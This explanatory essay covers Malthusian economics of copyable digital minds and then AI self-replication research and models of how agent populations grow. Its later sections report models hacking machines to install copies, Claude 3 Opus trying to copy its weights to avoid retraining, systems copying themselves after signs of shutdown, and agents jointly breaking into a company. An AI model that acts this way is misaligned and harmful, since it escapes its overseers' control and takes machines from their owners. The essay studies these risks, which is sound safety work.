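Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans reproducing this fast, using a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably restrict its use, since a few irresponsible people could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to cover a child's needs, or obtain one of a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, they might also have to share their vote with their duplicates.

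Each of these rules solves a different problem. Sharing votes removes the political reward for copying but leaves the financial one. A bond protects the public from supporting the copies, but investors will still post it if they expect the copy to earn enough. Only a limit on permits directly stops pay from falling. With 625 permits in the example, each would be worth $1 an hour, so it would matter a great deal who received them.

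Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Restricting digital minds in ways we wouldn't accept for ourselves may seem unjust, but this principle allows a limit on copying if we would accept the same limit for humans who could copy themselves just as easily. They think we probably would.

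### Whether one country could limit copying alone

Hanson told io9 that minimum wage laws could raise emulations' pay but would disadvantage the places that adopted them. He also expects employers to evade the laws with hidden copies, and warns that preventing this might take draconian enforcement. If a copy costs $1 an hour, hiding it saves the employer $1 an hour when the minimum wage is $2, and $9 an hour when it is $10.

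Suppose two countries would both like copies to earn at least $2 an hour. If only one sets this minimum, customers buy cheaper work from the other, and its data centres move there too. Each government might then rank the outcomes like this:

| Minimum pay | Rank for this government |
|---|---|
| Only in the other country | 3 (best) |
| In both countries | 2 |
| In neither country | 1 |
| Only in this country | 0 (worst) |

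This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better without a minimum whatever the other does, so neither adopts one, although both would prefer that both did. Copying and scarce land lower pay through Malthusian feedback, which doesn't require any failure of cooperation. That failure is a separate mechanism that keeps the governments from stopping the fall in pay.

The governments may not rank the outcomes this way, though. A government that mainly represents landowners wouldn't want a minimum even if every other country had one. A government that cares strongly about copies might keep its minimum despite the cost.

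The cost could also be smaller than it first appears. In the table, stopping at $2 halves output but saves three quarters of the running costs, so what remains after those costs falls by a quarter, from $2,500 to $1,875. A country could protect part of its own market by taxing imported machine work, although this wouldn't help it sell abroad. Jobs that copies must do on the spot, such as repairing buildings with robots, would be harder to move to another country than legal advice.

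How much a lasting disadvantage matters depends on the speed of growth. If one economy grows by 4 per cent a year and another by 3 per cent, the first takes about 72 years to double in size relative to the second. But if one doubles every month and the other every two months, the first grows 64-fold relative to the second in a year.

Shulman has this second kind of world in mind. He thinks a country with a productivity advantage could quickly gain overwhelming economic and military power. Other governments would abandon their restrictions to keep up, or the leading country might force them to. Hanson's claim is therefore persuasive if economies double in weeks or months. But if growth stays closer to its present pace, countries would have decades to negotiate.

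A limit on copying might also be easier to enforce than a limit on births. A woman can give birth in any house, but a large population of digital minds needs chips, electricity and cooling. The emulation economy Hanson pictures would be hard to hide, because it consists of a few huge, hot cities packed with computers, with pipes for cooling fluid taking up about half the space. Epoch AI can already estimate trends in the world's capacity to run AI models without access to every company's records.

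Counting chips doesn't reveal how many minds are running on them. Hanson estimates that running a mind twice as fast costs about twice as much, so the hardware for one mind at human speed could instead run a thousand minds at a thousandth of that speed. A tax on computing power avoids counting minds, but it also falls on ordinary computing, and better software could still get more work out of each chip.

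A competent tax office could probably manage these problems. The harder problem is that a data centre can move to a country without the tax. Because the hardware is visible, countries can more easily check whether others are keeping an agreement, but they still have an incentive to attract data centres by not taxing them.

Shulman suggests that emulations could do the checking. If two countries that distrust each other each had a government staffed by copies of a trusted emulation, they could send joint teams with copies from both sides to search for violations. To keep the teams from taking military secrets home, the countries could limit them to short, public messages and regularly return them to an earlier saved state. Any member could still report a violation.

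The same methods could support a very oppressive government. Shulman points out that there might be enough loyal copies to assign one to watch each resident, and that such a system could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. Countries that signed a treaty to prevent ruinous competition would therefore need to be sure they could control the inspectors.

Hanson doubts that bans would work without a world government, because someone would develop emulations elsewhere or make copies in secret. He also argues that delay could make the change more sudden and more unequal, because computers would keep getting cheaper and the first emulations could then multiply faster. He would rather tax copies and compensate the people who lose out, though he admits that this takes money from the poor and gives it to the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately.

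If the aim is only to support people who have lost their jobs, a tax on land rent would be better still. In the example, a government could take $625 of the landowners' $2,500 without reducing the number of copies or what they produce. But the tax would not raise the copies' pay, so it could not replace a limit on the number of copies if the aim is to improve the copies' lives.

### Whether life at running cost would be bad

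Hanson thinks these lives could be worth living. He compares an emulation who makes copies, knowing that each will be poorer than she is, to parents who accept the expense of children when they could have had a richer life of leisure without them. In the io9 interview, he adds that beautiful virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running the mind itself. A copy might also be able to retire cheaply by running very slowly.

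Hanson expects most emulated workers to be short-lived, however, because this saves hardware. An emulation who works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three times as much hardware per hour of work as a copy who works eight hours and then ends.

People disagree about whether ending a copy after a day is like death or like forgetting a day. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought or were inclined to think that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person does not. Shulman and Bostrom note that if dying young is a serious loss for someone who could have lived much longer, an economy of short-lived copies would cause this loss on an enormous scale.

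The copies' consent is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. After enough selection for willingness, nearly all copies would agree, whether or not the conditions were good. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a digital mind that wants only for at least fourteen stars to exist, to show how little a satisfied preference might mean. If a company owns the copies, it doesn't need their consent, so the argument doesn't apply.

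Bostrom worries that what makes these lives valuable would disappear. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argued that unrestrained evolution could gradually eliminate everything we care about while producing complex and intelligent systems. Shulman lists happiness, conscious experience and humour among the things that could be lost.

Hanson expects competition to remove pleasures that don't make a worker more productive. Consciousness could disappear in the same way if it used extra hardware and an unconscious system could do the work equally well. Competition could also lead emulations to accept risky changes to their minds, even if some caused insanity or altered their values.

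Hanson's virtual comforts may survive this competition because they cost little, but they would not benefit a mind that has lost the ability to enjoy them. Hanson and Bostrom therefore disagree more about what kind of minds would remain than about how poor the copies would be. The answer depends partly on whether enjoyment and consciousness help a mind to work, which nobody knows.

Bostrom proposed a worldwide policy to control which kinds of minds flourish. He thought that under some conditions nothing less would work, because groups that kept valuable traits that made them less competitive could lose to groups that gave those traits up. Raising everyone's pay might not be enough, because some minds would spend the extra money on expansion rather than enjoyment, and they would come to own most of the hardware unless the policy also limited copying.

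All of this assumes that digital minds can have good or bad lives. Hanson accepts that some people will doubt whether an emulation feels anything, although it would behave as if it did. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and add that some philosophers think a being can matter morally without consciousness. Because current AI agents don't reproduce the workings of a human brain, as an emulation would, their humanlike writing is much weaker evidence of feeling than an emulation's behavior would be.

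If the copies have no welfare, their poverty harms nobody, and only the effects on humans matter. If they do have welfare, there could be so many of them that their interests outweigh ours. Shulman and Bostrom propose giving humans 0.01 per cent of all resources and digital minds the rest, a compromise that does well in both cases. If digital minds made the economy 10,000 times larger, the human share would equal the whole of today's economy.

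Such a bargain is hard to sustain when one side vastly outnumbers the other. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the bargain. Choosing someone's wishes in advance to secure their consent seems manipulative, and many people would object if parents did it to their children by genetic engineering. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer may have no neutral option, since any digital mind must start with some preferences. They also think programmers might be able to add respect for humans without causing the inner conflict that we would fear in an engineered child.

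## Tests of AI self-replication and models of agent populations

So far, whoever made a copy had a right to the hardware it ran on. AI agents might also multiply without anyone's permission, by setting up more agents on machines they rented with their own earnings or broke into. Self-replication means an AI system sets up another working instance that can do the same.

A population that grew this way would be Malthusian if its members could copy themselves, if what they earned or seized determined how many copies they made, and if a larger population left less for each member. Researchers have so far mainly tested the first condition.

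### Copying in the laboratory

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 systems, each made of a language model and a program that let it run commands on a computer. They told each system to set up a copy of itself on a second machine and gave it the means to log in. An attempt succeeded if the copy ran independently and answered a greeting. Each system made ten attempts. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded seven times each. With so few attempts, the true success rate of those two could plausibly be from 40 to 89 per cent.

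Pan and colleagues mainly used models whose weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) anyone can download. A system that relied on a company's private model would still need that company's server after copying itself, so the company could stop the original and every copy at once. Even a model small enough to run on an ordinary personal computer copied itself three times out of ten.

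The British government's AI Security Institute splits self-replication into parts and tests them separately. Its RepliBench tests include passing the identity checks that banks require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

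These scores overstate how close the models were to replicating, because a real attempt must complete every part in sequence. A model with a 60 per cent chance at each of four parts would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. The models were also better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later steps of setting up a copy and keeping it running. The AI Security Institute warns that the tasks are simplified and thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

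A newer test by Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, combined the steps. Each agent had to break into a second machine and then set up a working copy there. The table shows results for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
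| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The rise within the Claude family took only nine months. But only the Qwen models, which come from the Chinese company Alibaba and which anyone can download, replicated themselves. Claude and GPT are private models that can't access their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead.

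Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. They started the larger Qwen model from a successful copy and set it against a new machine, where it copied itself in 9 per cent of attempts. From a copy of that copy, it succeeded in 6 per cent. The machines differed at each step, so the decline doesn't show that the copies were getting worse. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen model spread across four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. This was a single run, and they report no success rate.

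A population of AI agents can spread even if its success rate is low. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test in an isolated network where individual attempts to spread often failed, but the agents already running could keep trying until an attempt succeeded.

### Whether models try to copy themselves

In most of these tests, researchers told the agents to replicate. An agent that could do so might never try.

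In a 2024 experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also studied such attempts in fictional scenarios. These experiments measure whether a model tries to copy itself elsewhere, but provide little evidence about whether a copy could survive there.

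Other attempts at self-replication have also depended on the situation. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system copied itself without instruction after finding signs that people meant to shut it down. But Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

### Paying for the next copy

None of the copies in these experiments had to pay its own running costs. Air and colleagues estimate that renting hardware costs $1 to $2 an hour for the smaller Qwen model and $5 to $8 for the larger one. A copy of even the smaller model would therefore have to earn roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year to run continuously, and more to pay for another copy. RepliBench comes closest to testing whether a model could do this, because some of its tasks involve getting money and buying computing power, but a model can pass them without running a business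 that covers its costs.

When an agent runs on a stolen machine, the owner pays for it, but the agent still has to find machines to steal. Air and colleagues made this easy. They chose the target and told the agent where it was. They left the target undefended, with one simple weakness, and equipped it with the expensive processors that the model needs. Few machines on the internet have such processors, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

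The experiments show even less about selection, which needs heritable differences. A Qwen agent passed on its weights unchanged, so its copies had no heritable differences. A Claude agent that installed Qwen passed on none of the ability that had made it successful. The Malthusian feedback doesn't depend on selection.

The feedback needs crowding, which nobody has tested either. The longest chain produced three new copies before the researchers stopped it, so the agents never had to compete for machines. We have to use models to study larger populations.

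### When a population of agents grows

Crawley and Tanaka developed their model after hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in July 2026 to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They wanted to know when a population of unauthorized agents would grow and when it would die out.

An agent counts as part of the population only once it is running and can help add others, so a file of copied weights doesn't count. New members can be copies, different models, or existing agents that join the group. Agents leave the population when someone shuts them down or they lose access to their hardware.

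Suppose first that every agent works alone. Write *N* for the number of agents, *q* for the chance that one agent's attempt to add others succeeds, and κ (kappa) for the average number it adds if it does. During the time one attempt takes, τ (tau), the population loses a share μ (mu) of its agents. It then changes at the rate

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ)

The population grows if κ*q* is greater than μ and shrinks if κ*q* is smaller. The number of agents doesn't affect which happens, because doubling it doubles both the gains and the losses.

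The smaller Qwen model, for example, produced a working copy in 16 of 59 attempts, counting refusals as failures. That makes *q* about 0.27, and each success added one agent, so κ was 1. A population with these values would grow as long as it lost less than 27 per cent of its agents per attempt. Attempts took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, so losses could easily stay below that threshold. However, the researchers supplied a suitable machine for every attempt, so these values can't be used to forecast growth in the real world, where *q* would be much lower if agents had to find their own machines.

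### How cooperation can create a critical size

In 1932, the ecologists Warder Clyde Allee and Edith Bowen reported that goldfish in a group survived longer in poisoned water than a goldfish alone. Ecologists now call it an Allee effect when the members of a small population do better as their numbers increase. The effect is strong if a population below some critical size shrinks and one above it grows.

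It works in the opposite direction from Malthusian crowding, because an extra member helps the others, at least while there are few of them.

Crawley and Tanaka get a strong Allee effect by letting agents pool their work. All *N* agents now make one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*) and adds κ*N* agents if it does. The population grows if

κ*p*(*N*) > μ

They treat the attempt as a search through many possible sequences of steps, most of which fail. More agents can explore more sequences, but each further step multiplies the possibilities, so extra agents help less and less. If a group of *N*<sub>0</sub> agents succeeds with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>, a group of *N* succeeds with probability

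*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)(*N*/*N*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−β</sup>

β (beta) measures how much the agents gain from working together. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, β is 0.035, so doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent. The population needs a success rate of 20 per cent to replace its losses. A group of 16 agents succeeds 10 per cent of the time, so it dies out. A group of more than about 463 would grow, even though its individual agents are no more capable.

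Crawley and Tanaka conclude that testing a few agents can't show that thousands would be safe. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on computer-security tasks cover groups of at most 16. They propose that companies increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled conditions, and measure how success changes with group size before deploying more.

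This is sensible advice even if the model is wrong in detail. The value of 463 is unreliable, though, because it depends heavily on β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on one set of security tasks and got values of β between 0.025 and 0.069. With the example's other numbers unchanged, the critical size would be about 1,800 for the lowest β and about 90 for the highest. Each fit uses only three data points, and the tasks didn't involve adding agents to a population. Crawley and Tanaka say that their model doesn't establish whether any current population is near a threshold.

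### What happens when machines run short

In the main version of the model, a population that passes the critical size grows forever because Crawley and Tanaka hold κ constant, which assumes that agents never run short of machines, passwords or other systems to recruit. They note that κ should depend on *N* if resources become scarce, but they don't work out the consequences.

A simple way to add scarcity is to suppose that there are *K* usable machines, each with room for one agent, and that a successful attempt adds fewer agents as the free machines run out:

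κ = 1 − *N*/*K*

Let the agents work independently again, with *q* = 0.6 and μ = 0.3. Growth per agent is then 0.6(1 − *N*/*K*) − 0.3.

| Share of machines occupied | Agents added per success | Growth per agent in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.00 | +0.30 |
| 25% | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.25 | −0.15 |

The population stops growing when agents occupy half of the machines. Each success then adds half an agent on average, so a success rate of 0.6 just replaces the 30 per cent lost. If the population rises above this level, losses exceed gains and it shrinks.

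This resting point corresponds to subsistence income. An agent's gain from a success plays the role of income, and the population settles where that gain is just enough for replacement, at κ = μ/*q*. Doubling the number of usable machines doubles the number of agents, but each success again adds half an agent, much as new land in Ashraf and Galor's model supports more people at the same income.

When agents get better at copying themselves, they gain less from each success. If *q* rises from 0.6 to 0.9, agents fill two thirds of the machines, and each success adds only a third of an agent on average. Human subsistence income falls for the same reason when children cost less to raise. Better defences have the opposite effect. If μ rises to 0.45 while *q* stays at 0.6, agents occupy a quarter of the machines and each success adds 0.75 of an agent on average, just as endemic disease raises income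 among the survivors.

Scarcity can also stop a cooperating population from growing at all. The example with a critical size of 463 shows this if μ is set to 0.2 and κ falls as machines fill up. With 20,000 machines, the population grows once it has about 570 agents and levels off at about 4,800. With 10,000 machines, it shrinks at every size, because too few machines are free by the time there are enough agents to cooperate well.

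Crawley and Tanaka consider one upper limit on population growth, in which agents get in each other's way. In their example, a population grows only if it has between about 760 and 2,610 agents. This crowding comes from poor coordination, and agents could avoid it by splitting into separate groups, though that wouldn't give them any more machines to run on.

These examples still leave out the need to earn money. An agent that rents its machine has to pay the rent from its income, and if many agents sell the same services, their pay falls towards the cost of running them. The number of agents would then depend on demand for their services as well as on the supply of machines.

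### AI systems that depend on human help

Unlike agents that spread by theft, most AI systems today need people to run and repair them. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat us kindly for this reason. Lo and Zhao examined whether selection would favour such kindness in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026).

Lo and Zhao model lineages of AI copies that share a way of behaving and pass it on, such as a family of models from one company. In each generation, which lasts from a few months to a year, a copy either puts everything it earns into making more copies or gives up part of its earnings to provide a service to people. They call the second behaviour aligned. The copies don't need to care about people or plan ahead, because selection favours the lineages that grow fastest over many generations.

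Even if AI systems depend on people, helping people can survive as a trait only if people direct their support towards the copies that help. Suppose helpful copies make people richer, and people then support AI systems of every kind. Lineages that never help get the same support without using resources to help, so they grow faster.

Such support can work like insurance. The copies in a lineage share weights and equipment, so one fault can disable them all. If people restart only helpful copies, a lineage that has no helpful copies and cannot repair itself dies out the first time this happens. A lineage in which every copy helps would survive, but it grows more slowly than its rivals in normal times. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run often has both helpful and unhelpful copies.

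Lo and Zhao derive the best mixture. If people always restart helpful copies and never restart others, and give no other rewards, the helpful share is

(chance of failure ÷ cost of helping) − (chance of no failure × self-repair ÷ human repair)

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. Self-repair is how many copies each copy can expect to leave after a failure without human help, and human repair is how many more people add for each copy they support.

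Suppose that a failure occurs in 2 per cent of generations and helping costs a copy 10 per cent of its earnings. If the lineage can't repair itself, selection favours having 20 per cent of copies help. That share falls to zero once self-repair is about a fifth as effective as human repair. Even without self-repair, it falls to zero unless people are right more than about 86 per cent of the time about which copies helped, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

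### How a larger AI population dilutes human help

The helpful share can also fall because there are more AI copies. Suppose that people can restore 1,000 copies in total after a failure, and that each copy can restore 0.1 copies. When the population is very small, about 20 per cent of copies help. At 1,000 copies, there is much less human help per copy, and the best share is about 10 per cent. Above about 2,040 copies, selection favours no helping, even though people and machines are just as good at repairs as before.

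In this example, the lineages can grow without people if each copy leaves more than about 1.05 copies in a normal generation. Their numbers then increase without limit, human help becomes negligible, and helping disappears permanently.

If they can't, failures keep cutting the population back, and helping may return while there are few copies. Human help is then a fixed factor, like Malthus's land. In the first case, there is no fixed factor. Lo and Zhao's model places no limit on chips or electricity, so its unlimited growth is no better evidence about a finite world than the unlimited growth in Crawley and Tanaka's.

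Lineages might also use resources to repair themselves. Lo and Zhao find that selection then favours whichever of helping people or self-repair gives more protection for the same resources. A small improvement in self-repair technology can therefore eliminate helping abruptly rather than gradually.

### When people survive alongside AI

Selection might favour AI copies that give people some help, but not enough for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, the copies' helpful activity makes the human population grow faster and their self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly. Both effects get stronger as the number of copies per person rises.

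If self-directed activity does as much harm as helpful activity does good, and these effects can grow without limit, at least half of the copies must help, so the 20 per cent in the earlier example would be too few. If AI could also outgrow people without their support, the human population would eventually fall towards zero.

In the model, people are safer if AI systems can't repair themselves. As the human population shrinks, it can do fewer repairs, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. With fewer AI copies, the human population recovers. The two populations may rise and fall repeatedly, but in this case AI can't drive people to extinction.

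If AI systems can repair themselves and the amount of help they get from people depends on the size of the human population, the outcome can depend on luck. More people can offer more help, which encourages more copies to be helpful and allows the human population to grow. A smaller population can offer less help, which leads fewer copies to be helpful and can shrink the population further. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories that started identically and differed only in when failures occurred. In 52 per cent of them, the share of helpful copies reached the level people needed within ten human generations.

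Lo and Zhao add that people may stop rewarding helpful systems, in a process that resembles a tragedy of the commons. Checking how a system behaves takes effort, while everyone benefits if more systems help. In their model, people who check have fewer descendants than those who leave it to others, so the checkers die out if the benefits are shared equally.

The problem is real, but the model makes it look harder to solve than it is. It treats checking AI systems as a trait that people inherit, and it allows between 25 and 120 generations of AI for each human one. People can learn the habit from their neighbours within their own lifetimes, or pay a public agency to check AI systems for everyone. Hardin's argument against appeals to conscience had the same weakness.

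Lo and Zhao also assume that AI copies harm people. They don't explain how a copy that spends its earnings on more copies would reduce the number of humans. Such a copy might compete with people for land and electricity, or it might do paid work that people value. We can use the model to calculate how much helpful activity would offset a given harm, but not to find out whether that harm would occur.
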